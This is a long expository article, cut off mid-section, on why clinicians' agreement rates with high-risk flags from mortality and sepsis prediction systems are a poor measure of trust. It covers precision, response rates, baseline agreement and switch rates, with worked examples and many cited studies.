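# Expert agreement with high-risk flags as a measure of trust in decision-support systems

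## What the agreement rate is and why it is read as trust

A decision-support system is software that helps a professional judge a case, for instance by estimating how likely a patient is to die or a child is to come to harm. Many of these systems raise a flag when the estimate is high, and some then ask the doctor, nurse or caseworker whether they agree. The agreement rate is the share of flags that these experts agree with. Hospitals and researchers often treat it as a measure of trust, reasoning that experts who agree with most of a system's flags must trust the system.

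BJC HealthCare, a hospital group based in St. Louis, runs a system of this kind. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes its use at one 425-bed community hospital. On a patient's second day in the hospital, a machine learning model used the electronic record to estimate the risk that the patient would soon die or leave for hospice care. If the risk score was above 0.25, a member of the study team checked the record and sent a secure chat message, with multiple-choice replies, to the patient's hospitalist (a doctor who looks after inpatients). The message encouraged the doctor to have a goals-of-care discussion with the patient about what the patient wanted from treatment.

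Hospitalists across the group could answer these alerts by agreeing or disagreeing. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) counted 1,830 answered alerts between December 2020 and December 2024. Hospitalists disagreed with 15.7% of them, so the agreement rate among answered alerts was about 84%.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The score is the model's output for one case, and the outcome is the event it predicts, here death within 30 days. A flag is a notice that the score has passed the threshold, which is a chosen cut-off. The BJC team used 0.25 because, in preliminary data, patients above it died or entered hospice about 6.8 times as often as patients below it. A lower threshold flags more of the patients who die, but it also produces more false alarms.

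In a hypothetical hospital, a model scores 10,000 patients, of whom 500 die within 30 days. The model flags 1,000 patients, and 300 of those die.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who died (300 of 1,000, or 30%). Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged (300 of 500, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of survivors whom the model flagged (700 of 9,500, or about 7.4%). Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which here is 92.6%. Readers can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that were wrong, which is 70% in this hospital because the same 700 patients are divided by the 1,000 flagged patients instead of the 9,500 survivors.

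Precision also depends on how common the outcome is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, is used in a hospital where only 100 of 10,000 patients die, it flags 60 of the dying and about 730 survivors, so its precision falls below 8%. Something similar may have happened to a model at Indiana University for patients transferred from other hospitals. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, a pilot study of that model, cites a precision of 68% from the model's development. In the pilot, 21 of the 84 flagged patients died, or 25%. The two figures use slightly different definitions of death, and the pilot left out patients who went straight to intensive care or died within a day, so the drop doesn't show that the model got worse. But it illustrates that precision measured in one group of patients may not hold in another.

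The last of the usual measures is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which describes how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; the Indiana model had 0.90. We can't calculate the full AUC from the table above because it doesn't include the individual scores. Treating the flag as a score with two values, yes and no, gives 0.76.

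These numbers do not depend on whether doctors agree. If the doctors in the invented hospital accepted all 1,000 flags, the agreement rate would be 100% and precision would still be 30%. Nor is a higher agreement rate necessarily better. A doctor with perfect foresight who took "agree" to mean "this patient will die" would accept only 300 flags, for an agreement rate of 30%. If the same doctor took it to mean "this patient is at high risk", they could reasonably accept far more, since flagged patients die at six times the hospital's average rate.

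### Trust, reliance and the click

Much of the later research on this subject takes its definitions from Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review published in 2004. They treated trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help in an uncertain situation, and is willing to depend on it even though its errors could do harm. Reliance is a behaviour: the person lets the system's output change what they decide or do. (Acting on a flag is one form of it, compliance; treating an unflagged case as safe is another, reliance on silence, and an answer to a flag can't reveal it.)

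Lee and See placed trust and reliance in a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

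When a doctor clicks "agree" on a flag for an 88-year-old with advanced cancer and failing kidneys, the click records a judgement about the patient. The doctor may think the model is useless and still agree, because the patient is obviously very ill. The click doesn't show reliance either, since the doctor may already have planned the goals-of-care discussion. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. A doctor who trusts the model in general may reject one flag because the family has mentioned something that isn't in the record. Another may click "disagree", feel uneasy, reread the chart and change the treatment, thereby relying on the flag without having agreed with it.

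The agreement rate is still worth using because it is easy to collect and doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how they felt. Lee and See also observed that people tend to rely on automation they trust, so a hospital whose agreement rate fell from 84% to 40% in a month would be right to investigate. The problem is treating the rate as equivalent to trust.

Laboratory researchers have treated agreement as trust for years. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Highlighting random words in the review raised this "trust" significantly. People may have come to think better of the model, or they may just have gone along with a more impressive-looking screen, and the measure can't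 distinguish the two. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues compared this experiment with one on university admissions, which measured trust with a survey scale and found that explanations did not change it. Both experiments reported results about trust, but the first measured a behaviour and the second an attitude. Scharowski and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch helps explain why the evidence on explanations and trust is so mixed.

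*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) used agreement as one of two trust measures, but noted that it also counts trials in which the person and the machine reached the same answer independently. Using agreement to measure trust is common but not universal. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found an agreement percentage in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, after excluding studies that used only measures such as agreement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found 57 healthcare studies that measured trust explicitly. Of these, 41 used self-reports and 17 used observed behaviour such as adoption or overrides; some used both.

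### Two measures in one experiment

*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of measure on the same doctors. Forty-seven critical-care physicians from five Israeli hospitals each received three patient cases. In each case, a simulated machine learning system predicted whether the patient had bacteremia (bacteria in the blood).

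Each physician used one of three screens, with 15 or 16 physicians per screen. The first listed the ten measurements that mattered most to the algorithm, many of which clinicians don't normally use. The second listed the measurements that clinicians do use, with their normal ranges. The third showed the same measurements as the second, but physicians had to type in the patient's values first. After reading the case and exploring the screen, each physician requested the prediction and then answered whether they agreed with it. The number of agreements, from 0 to 3, was the behavioural measure of trust. The other measure was a questionnaire at the end, in which physicians rated 14 items from 1 to 7 on how understandable, competent and reliable the system seemed.

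Agreement did not differ between the screens, but on the questionnaire, physicians who saw the familiar clinical measurements reported more trust than those who saw the algorithm's own list (P = .05, right at the usual cut-off). The gap was clearest in how competent they thought the system was. The two measures were somewhat related, since physicians who agreed all three times rated the information as more relevant than those who never agreed. Still, someone who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the choice of screen made no difference to trust. Katzburg and colleagues came close to saying this when they reported the agreement result as a finding that the conditions were not associated with "the participants' trust in the system".

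The study can't show which measure was closer to the truth. Agreement was a count from 0 to 3, with about 15 people per group, so the study could detect only a large effect. Even with a larger sample, agreement would reflect both trust in the system and skill at recognising bacteremia, because every prediction in the experiment was accurate. A good physician who ignored the system completely could still have agreed all three times.

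An experiment with deliberately wrong advice removes that ambiguity. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports on 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, who each judged 21 short fictional cases, 11 of which came with a wrong AI recommendation. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%), compared with 568 of 680 right ones (84%). The 66% overall agreement rate hides that difference. The participants were online volunteers with unverified credentials, and averages can't show that the people who doubted a recommendation were the ones who accepted it. But the result is hard to reconcile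 with the idea that acceptance simply reflects trust.

### Four questions behind one percentage

When a hospital reports that doctors agree with 84% of flags, readers tend to take this figure as an answer to at least one of four questions. Answering any of them requires data that the doctors' clicks don't contain.

Finding out whether experts like the system requires asking them, by questionnaire or interview, and preferably about particular kinds of case. In a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found that 75% would trust AI somewhat or strongly for stable ward patients, but only 44% would for critically ill patients in intensive care. An overall agreement rate would hide that gap, which matters for a mortality model because it is meant to find the patients for whom clinicians trust AI least.

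The agreement rate doesn't measure whether flags change experts' decisions. Measuring that requires knowing what the experts would have done without the flag, including how many flagged patients they would have called high risk anyway (the baseline agreement), and what they did afterwards. In the Indiana pilot, hospitalists agreed that all 42 patients in the alerted group were at risk of dying, an agreement rate of 100%. When asked to grade the risk by their own judgement, they called it high for 8 patients and mild for 17. They planned a goals-of-care discussion or a palliative care consultation for 9. Chi and colleagues compared 168 patients whose doctors received the BJC message with 168 similar patients at neighbouring hospitals whose doctors did not, and found documented discussions for 100 of the first group and 27 of the second. This is decent evidence that the message changed practice,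 but the message also urged doctors to have the discussion, so the difference can't all be attributed to the risk score.

Measuring the model's accuracy requires outcomes for both flagged and unflagged patients. In the invented hospital, a complete record of clicks on the 1,000 flags would not show that 300 of the flagged patients died, or that the model missed another 200 patients who died. Doctors' agreement is a poor substitute for outcomes because the doctors have already seen the flag when they answer, so their opinion is not independent.

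A system can be accurate and change decisions without leaving anyone better off. Finding out whether it helps requires a comparison group, ideally a randomised one, and a decision about what counts as help. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a trial with 20,506 cancer patients in which clinicians received mortality predictions together with prompts to talk to patients about their illness and priorities. The share of encounters with high-risk patients that included such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The share of patients who received cancer drugs at the very end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The rise in conversations is a change in clinicians' decisions. The fall in drug use comes closer to a benefit, although less treatment near death is a gain only for patients who would have wanted less of it.

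## Deciding what counts as agreement

Two hospitals with identical records could report very different agreement rates. Suppose a hospital's model raises 1,000 flags in a year, each for a different patient. Doctors answer 700 of the flags and click "agree" on 595. For 350 of the 1,000 patients, a doctor holds the recommended goals-of-care discussion. The hospital could report agreement as 85% of answered flags, 59.5% of all flags, or 35% if it counts only flags followed by the discussion.

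| Calculation | Rate | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 595 of 700 answers | 85% | When doctors answer a flag, how often do they agree? |
| 595 of 1,000 flags | 59.5% | How often does a flag lead to a recorded "agree"? |
| 350 of 1,000 flags | 35% | How often does the recommended action follow a flag? |

The first figure leaves out every flag that doctors ignored. The second counts an ignored flag as a refusal. The third doesn't measure opinions, and it includes discussions that doctors would have held without a flag. The hospital might also want to know what share of agreements led to a discussion, but it can't get this by dividing 350 by 595, because some of the discussions may have followed a "disagree" or no answer. It would have to match each click to the patient's chart.

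Many evaluations don't report agreement at all. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting clinical evaluations of AI decision support, lists agreement between people and the system as an item to report, but the review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found that only two of six clinical evaluations had assessed it.

### The wording of the question

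The Indiana University pilot had an agreement rate of 100%, largely because of what the investigators asked. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* describes how they calculated risk scores for newly transferred patients and messaged the hospitalist on the patient's second day if the score passed the threshold. The hospitalist examined the patient and then answered questions in a secure messaging system. The investigators asked whether the hospitalist agreed that the patient was at risk of dying within 30 days, and whether that risk was mild, moderate or high. They also asked whether the hospitalist had used a risk score or their own judgement, and whether they planned to offer a goals-of-care discussion or consult palliative care.

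Almost any patient sick enough to need a transfer is at some risk of dying, so it is easy to agree that such a patient is "at risk". Of the 42 patients, the hospitalists rated 17 as mild risk, 17 as moderate and 8 as high. The agreement rate would have been 19% if only "high" had counted as agreement, and 60% if "moderate" had counted too.

The hospitalists' grades also distinguished between patients quite well, which their yes-or-no answers could not show because they answered "yes" for everybody. In the paper's breakdown by survival, which differs from its main tally by one patient, 4 of the 7 patients rated high died, compared with 4 of 17 rated moderate and 1 of 18 rated mild.

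Of the 9 patients for whom the hospitalists planned a discussion or a palliative care consultation, 7 had a discussion within 72 hours. In a comparison group of 42 patients from the month before the pilot, 4 had such a plan, and 2 of those had a discussion within 72 hours. The paper gives p < 0.001 for the difference between 9 plans and 4, but an ordinary chi-square test on those counts gives about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference.

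Doctors accept fewer flags when accepting one means making a diagnosis. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, looks for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. After an alert, the doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that doctors confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. That is less than half of BJC's 84%, but it doesn't show that Hopkins doctors trusted their system less. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous sepsis alert. The hospital must also decide whether to count a pause as an answer, since a doctor who pauses an alert has neither agreed nor disagreed.

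Some hospitals ask clinicians what they expect to happen to a patient instead of how they react to a model. *Promoting early goals of care conversations in the CICU* (Ushpol, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) used the "surprise question" in a cardiac intensive care unit: "Would you be surprised if this patient died within the next 6 months?" A "no" suggests that the clinician considers death plausible, whether or not any model has flagged the patient.

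### "High risk" and "appropriate for a conversation"

Another approach is to ask clinicians whether a patient needs what the flag is meant to prompt, without asking them to judge the risk. Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, took this approach at a community cancer practice in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. For four weeks, they gave 15 clinicians printed lists of patients who had upcoming appointments and a predicted risk of at least 30% of dying within six months. At a weekly meeting, the clinicians marked whether patients were appropriate for a conversation about goals and end-of-life preferences. They assessed 171 of the 328 patients listed and marked 100 of those 171 (58%) as appropriate.

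Clinicians answered "yes" for 58% of the patients the model flagged as high-risk, but they were judging whether to have a conversation about goals that week, not whether the prediction was right. A patient can be very likely to die soon and still be the wrong person to approach, because the family may have refused such a conversation or the oncologist may have held one a month ago. Parikh and colleagues mention the known preferences of patients and families as a practical reason for a "no". A patient with years to live may also want to discuss their goals now. Clinicians could therefore answer "no" without thinking the model had overestimated the risk, or "yes" without expecting the patient to die within six months.

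The scores fit this reading, since the average predicted risk was 67% for patients marked as appropriate and 64% for the others, a difference that chance could explain (P = .15). If the clinicians had mainly been judging risk, and their estimates had roughly matched the model's, the gap should have been larger. This is weak evidence, though, because everyone on the list had already passed the 30% threshold, which left less room for a difference.

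### Who answers, and when

*Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, the protocol for a trial in primary care, includes two acceptance rates for the same patients. One is the share whom palliative care specialists accept, and the other is the share whom both the specialists and primary care accept. The second can't exceed the first, because it requires two approvals. The protocol calls both rates "positive predictive value", the usual medical name for precision, although neither depends on whether the patient dies.

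The people who built a model are not ideal judges of it, and the Indiana investigators sensibly left their own hospitalist team out of the pilot. Agreement also depends on whether anyone filters the flags before doctors see them. In the BJC study by Chi and colleagues, a team member first read the charts and removed patients who already had a documented discussion, a palliative care order or limits on resuscitation, among other exclusions. The team then enrolled at most four patients a day, giving priority to those with the highest scores. A hospitalist who agreed with a flag was therefore agreeing with the combined choice of the model and a human reviewer. Without the filter, agreement could have been lower, because the reviewer removed patients who were about to go home, or higher, because the reviewer also removed some of the sickest.

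The Indiana hospitalists answered after examining the patient, whereas the cancer clinicians answered from a printed list before the appointment. Before a visit, a doctor has only memory, the chart and the flag to go on, so the flag probably has more influence. Doctors using TREWS highly valued seeing the patient before accepting an alert. At their request, the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction that a doctor could verify. Henry and colleagues warn that doctors may reject predictions that come too early to check. A hospital that flags patients earlier may therefore see its agreement rate fall even if the predictions are just as accurate.

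Giving doctors time to examine the patient means waiting for their answers. Doctors at five hospitals evaluated 53% of 31,591 TREWS alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. If the hospitals had stopped recording answers after an hour, they would have missed two in five of the eventual answers, quite possibly those about the more difficult patients.

A flag can also arrive too late. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports on 67 trainee doctors who found their hospital's sepsis alert, or the accompanying advice tool, unhelpful. About 69% of them said the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders. A trainee in that position could truthfully click "agree" without learning anything from the alert.

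### Counting actions instead of clicks

In *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (2019), accepting a flag meant accepting a palliative care consultation. Patients on general medical wards with a predicted six-month mortality risk of at least 30% were due a consultation on their second day unless their team opted out. The teams accepted 77 consultations across 134 admissions, or 57%. According to the Indiana paper, they declined the rest because the patients had no palliative care needs, so here too refusing did not necessarily mean disagreeing about the risk.

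BJC also asks doctors about action, as Nathan Moore, medical director of its accountable care organisation, explains in Healthcare Innovation's *How BJC HealthCare Got Better at Advanced Care Planning Discussions*. When a high-risk patient has no recorded goals-of-care discussion, the programme asks the doctor in charge whether they would like to hold one or have the programme's staff do it. A doctor who thinks the risk score is much too high can still choose either option, because neither requires an opinion about the score.

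*Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme after it expanded to 8 of BJC's 10 adult hospitals. A staff member at each site organises the messages, which go from person to person. The programme also added palliative care staff to handle the extra work and trained more than 300 clinicians in four-hour sessions, where they practised difficult conversations with people playing patients. Doctors responded to 93% of the messages. Where the patient had no earlier discussion on record, 54% of responding doctors chose to start one themselves and 24% asked palliative care to do it.

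Moore has also said that hospitalists choose to have the conversation themselves more than two-thirds of the time, which is higher than the 54% figure. The two figures are consistent if Moore left out the doctors who chose neither option, because 54% is 69% of the 78% who chose one. Neither figure is comparable with the 84% agreement rate from the 2026 analysis by Saleska and colleagues, which covers only alerts with an "agree" or "disagree" answer.

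Choosing to start a discussion doesn't guarantee that it takes place. The best BJC evidence on whether discussions took place is the matched study by Chi and colleagues, who searched patients' charts and did not count a bare statement such as "full code" (meaning that staff should attempt resuscitation). They found documented discussions for 60% of the patients whose doctors received a message, compared with 16% of the matched patients at neighbouring hospitals.

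To account for existing differences between the hospitals, Chi and colleagues also looked at similar patients from before the programme. At the programme's hospital, 15 of 94 had a documented discussion, compared with 12 of 107 at the others. The odds of a discussion (patients who had one divided by patients who did not) were therefore about 1.5 times as high at the programme's hospital before the messages began, and about 7.7 times as high afterwards. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 5.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 13.42. Chi and colleagues say this means discussions were five times more likely, but that overstates the effect because odds grow faster than probabilities. The 60% share is 3.7 times the 16% share. This is still a large difference, and the doctors had received no communication training at that stage. The main weakness is that the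 study was not randomised and took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when care was changing at every hospital.

A randomised trial found a smaller effect, and its results depended on whose actions were counted. In *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 hospital doctors to receive notifications about high-risk patients or to receive none. Notified doctors documented a conversation with 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% for the others. When conversations documented by any clinician were counted, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perhaps some notified doctors held conversations that a colleague would otherwise have held. The trial was too small to settle this, but a hospital that counts only the notified doctors' actions could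 overestimate how much the flags benefit patients.

Charts are also an imperfect record of what happened. In *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention*, researchers asked 128 patients or their representatives whether they had had a goals-of-care discussion since admission, and compared the answers with the charts. The two matched only 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The respondents were not necessarily right, since 20 of the 57 who first reported a discussion later said there had been none. But documented discussions may increase partly because doctors record more of the discussions they have. Moore acknowledges this about BJC, where the share of hospital stays with a recorded discussion grew from 1.2% in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024, partly because the hospitals had standardised how doctors record them.

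### Repeat flags and missing answers

The invented hospital flagged each patient once, but many real systems flag the same patient repeatedly. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reported 895 alerts for 406 patients over about three months at a paediatric intensive care unit in Michigan, and 54% of the alerts were repeats.

If every flag is counted separately, a few patients can dominate the agreement rate. Suppose that doctors agree with a single flag for each of 90 patients, and that another 10 patients each set off ten flags, all of which doctors reject. The agreement rate is 47% by flag (90 of 190) but 90% by patient (90 of 100). Counting flags makes sense for measuring how much the system interrupts doctors. To measure how often doctors agree that a flagged patient is high-risk, it's better to count each patient once, using a rule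 that the hospital fixed in advance, such as taking the first answer. Taking the most favourable answer would push the rate up, because every repeat flag gives the doctor another chance to agree.

Unanswered flags are usually a bigger problem. Henry and colleagues note that with most systems, either users respond to only 6–45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a major health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. BJC's 93% is exceptional, plausibly because a personal message from a colleague is harder to ignore than a pop-up.

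The doctors who answer may differ from those who don't. Some may close a flag without comment because they think it's absurd, which would make the rate among answers too high. Others may agree and go straight to the patient without returning to the screen, which would make it too low. In the invented hospital, the true rate would be 59.5% if doctors would have rejected all 300 unanswered flags, and 89.5% if they would have accepted them all. Both extremes are unlikely, but the hospital can't narrow the range from the log alone. It could do so by asking doctors about a random sample of the unanswered flags.

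A very low response rate can make a favourable result almost meaningless. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an emergency department that paged doctors about missing steps in sepsis treatment. The alerts were rated helpful in 61 (87%) of the 70 surveys returned. But the system had sent 371 pages, so there was less than one favourable survey for every six pages.

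### How precise the rate is

Even when no answers are missing, the rate is only an estimate of how doctors will respond to future flags. A confidence interval shows part of that uncertainty. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of independent answers, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 595 agreements in 700 answers, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/700), or about 0.0135. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 85%, from 82.4% to 87.6%.

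That interval is too narrow, because the answers are not independent. Suppose 20 doctors gave 35 answers each. Some will agree with nearly everything and others will rarely agree, so a doctor's 35th answer adds less information than a new doctor's first. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much more similar one doctor's answers are to each other than to other doctors' answers. When ρ is 0, it makes no difference who answered, and when ρ is 1, each doctor always gives the same answer, so the 700 answers contain no more information than 20.

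For values in between, statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per doctor. With 35 answers per doctor and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.1 = 4.4. The 700 answers carry as much information as about 159 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 79.5% and 90.5%. A ρ of 0.1 is not extreme, since in this example it means that the doctors' individual agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

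Collecting more answers from the same doctors doesn't help much. With 20 doctors and a ρ of 0.1, the log can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent answers, however many flags each doctor answers. If 70 doctors gave 10 answers each, the same total of 700 would be equivalent to about 368 independent answers.

The simple formula also fails when everyone agrees. For the Indiana pilot's 42 out of 42, it gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Wilson's method, which works better near 0% and 100%, gives an interval from 92% to 100%. But this method also treats the answers as independent, although they came from four teams of two hospitalists.

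In the cancer survey, Parikh and colleagues concluded that most of the flagged patients were appropriate for a conversation. Treating the 171 answers as independent gives an interval from 51% to 66%, which supports that conclusion. But only 15 clinicians answered, and if the correlation among answers from the same clinician (ρ) is 0.1, the interval widens to 48% to 69%, so "most" is no longer certain. The missing answers add even more uncertainty, because the share could be anywhere from 30% to 78% depending on how the clinicians would have judged the listed patients they never assessed.

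## Estimating how often experts would have agreed without the flag

Doctors often agree with a flag because they and the model use the same information. A mortality model takes the patient's age, diagnoses and test results from the electronic record, which the doctor also reads. To find out how many of the doctors' judgments the flags changed, a hospital has to estimate its baseline agreement, the share of flagged patients whom doctors would have called high-risk without seeing the flag.

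### Splitting the agreement rate

Let *b* be the baseline agreement, the share of flagged patients whom doctors would have called high-risk without the flag. Seeing the flag can change a doctor's answer in either direction. Let *s* be the share of would-be disagreements that become agreements, and let *r* be the share of would-be agreements that become disagreements, perhaps because a doctor who is tired of false alarms rejects flags by reflex.

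The observed agreements then come from two sources. Some are would-be agreers who were not put off, who make up *b*(1 − *r*) of all flags. The others are would-be disagreers who came round, who make up (1 − *b*)*s*. Adding the two gives the agreement rate, *A*:

*A* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*s* − *br*

If the flag never makes experts disagree when they would otherwise have agreed, *r* is zero and the equation rearranges to *s* = (*A* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). Suppose two hospitals each raise 1,000 flags and report 85% agreement, but have different baselines.

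| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agreement (*b*) | 80% | 40% |
| Would-be disagreers | 200 | 600 |
| Won over by the flag | 50 | 450 |
| Share won over (*s*) | 25% | 75% |
| Agreement rate (*A*) | 85% | 85% |

The flags changed nine times as many answers in the second hospital, although the agreement rates are identical. An agreement rate of 85% could also occur with a baseline of 85%, in which case the flags changed nothing. Judging whether the changed answers were better requires data on outcomes.

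When baseline agreement is high, a small error in *b* greatly changes *s*. If the first hospital's true baseline were 83%, the flag would have changed the minds of only 12% of the experts who would otherwise have disagreed, compared with 35% if the baseline were 77%.

The assumption about *r* matters too, because setting it to zero gives the lowest value of *s* that fits the data. If the flag caused 10% of the would-be agreers in the first hospital to disagree, there would be 80 fewer agreements. For the total to still be 850, the flag must have caused 130 of the 200 would-be disagreers to agree, which makes *s* 65% instead of 25%.

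Some evidence suggests that *r* is usually small. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave science questions to laypeople and diagnostic cases to doctors. Participants answered, saw an AI prediction and then gave a final answer. The researchers left out cases in which the first answer matched the AI's, because people almost always kept those answers. But a doctor who sees the flag first has no earlier answer to stick to, so *r* could be higher in ordinary use.

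A flag with a low *s* can still be useful. In the first hospital, doctors already considered 800 of the 1,000 patients high-risk, but they may not yet have discussed goals of care with all of them. The flag could have reminded them to do so without changing their view of the risk.

### Asking for a judgement first

The most direct way to estimate baseline agreement is to ask the doctor whether the patient is at high risk, record the answer, then reveal the flag and ask again. This is a two-step workflow, whereas in a one-step workflow the doctor sees the flag straight away. With two answers for each patient, the hospital can calculate *b*, *s* and *r* separately. It also has to ask about some unflagged patients, or doctors would soon realise that being asked means the patient has been flagged.

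Researchers use several measures to compare people's answers with the system's. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, and the table shows how many of them used each of three such measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers | 8 |
| Switch fraction, or switch rate | Switches to the system's answer ÷ first answers that disagreed with it | 8 |
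| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final answer ÷ distance from first answer to advice | 1 |

Studies measure agreement and switching more often than these counts suggest, because the review excluded studies that measured only these. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used a workflow with two or more steps. However, 20 of the 22 also relied on laypeople or crowd workers, so most of what researchers know about switching comes from people with no professional stake in the answer.

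The agreement fraction is the agreement rate (*A*), and the switch rate is *s*. Weight of advice applies to numerical answers. If a doctor puts the risk of death at 20%, the model estimates 60% and the doctor moves to 30%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. This captures partial influence, which a yes-or-no answer would not show. However, the usual formula ignores direction, so a doctor who moved from 20% down to 10% after the same advice would also score 0.25. The weight is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

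The switch rate can be hard to estimate precisely because it uses only the cases where the expert first disagreed. If doctors answer 700 flags and baseline agreement is 80%, only 140 answers count towards it. A switch rate of 25% would then have a 95% interval of about 18% to 32%, and allowing for the similarity among each doctor's answers would widen it.

### High agreement with little influence

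*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied measures of this kind to four medical experiments with more than 300 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians looked for lesions in knee MRI scans, spinal fractures in X-rays, abnormal heart rhythms in ECGs, or bowel disease in endoscopy videos. In each experiment, they answered first on their own and again after seeing the AI's output. Three of the experiments used a simulated AI with a preset accuracy.

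Agreement with the AI ranged from 71% to 81%. The researchers' influence index is clinicians' agreement with the AI in their final answers minus their agreement in their first answers, both corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is zero if seeing the AI's output left agreement unchanged.

| Task | Agreement | Influence index | Estimated baseline | Estimated switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
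| Endoscopy | 81% | 0.13 | 75% | 28% |
| ECG | 79% | 0.18 | 69% | 32% |
| X-ray | 72% | 0.27 | 58% | 45% |
| MRI | 71% | 0.00 | 71% | 10% |

The last two columns follow from other figures in the paper. In the X-ray experiment, orthopaedists changed their answer after 24% of the AI's recommendations, including 19% where they switched to the AI's answer. The question was yes-or-no, so in the other 5% they must have switched away from the AI's answer. First answers therefore matched the AI's in 72 − 19 + 5 = 58% of cases, and the orthopaedists switched to the AI's answer in 19 of every 42 initial disagreements, or 45%. By the same figures, *r* is about 9%, so it isn't always negligible. All these estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

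The X-ray and MRI experiments had almost the same agreement rate, but the AI changed many answers in the X-ray experiment and had no net effect in the MRI one. A plausible reason is that the MRI radiologists were already right 79% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time, so they had little reason to defer to it. The X-ray result is much less certain because it comes from only 84 decisions, made by seven orthopaedists on 12 images.

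The index and the agreement rate are on different scales, so an index of 0.27 doesn't mean that the AI influenced 27% of answers. Campagner and colleagues count changes in confidence as well as changed answers, because advice can make someone more or less sure of an answer without changing it.

### How asking first changes the answers

Asking for a judgement first takes time and can also change how people respond to the flag. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this with 298 online participants. Each participant read the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also gave predictions, which were wrong for four of the 15 students. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a one-step or a two-step workflow, with or without explanations of the AI's predictions.

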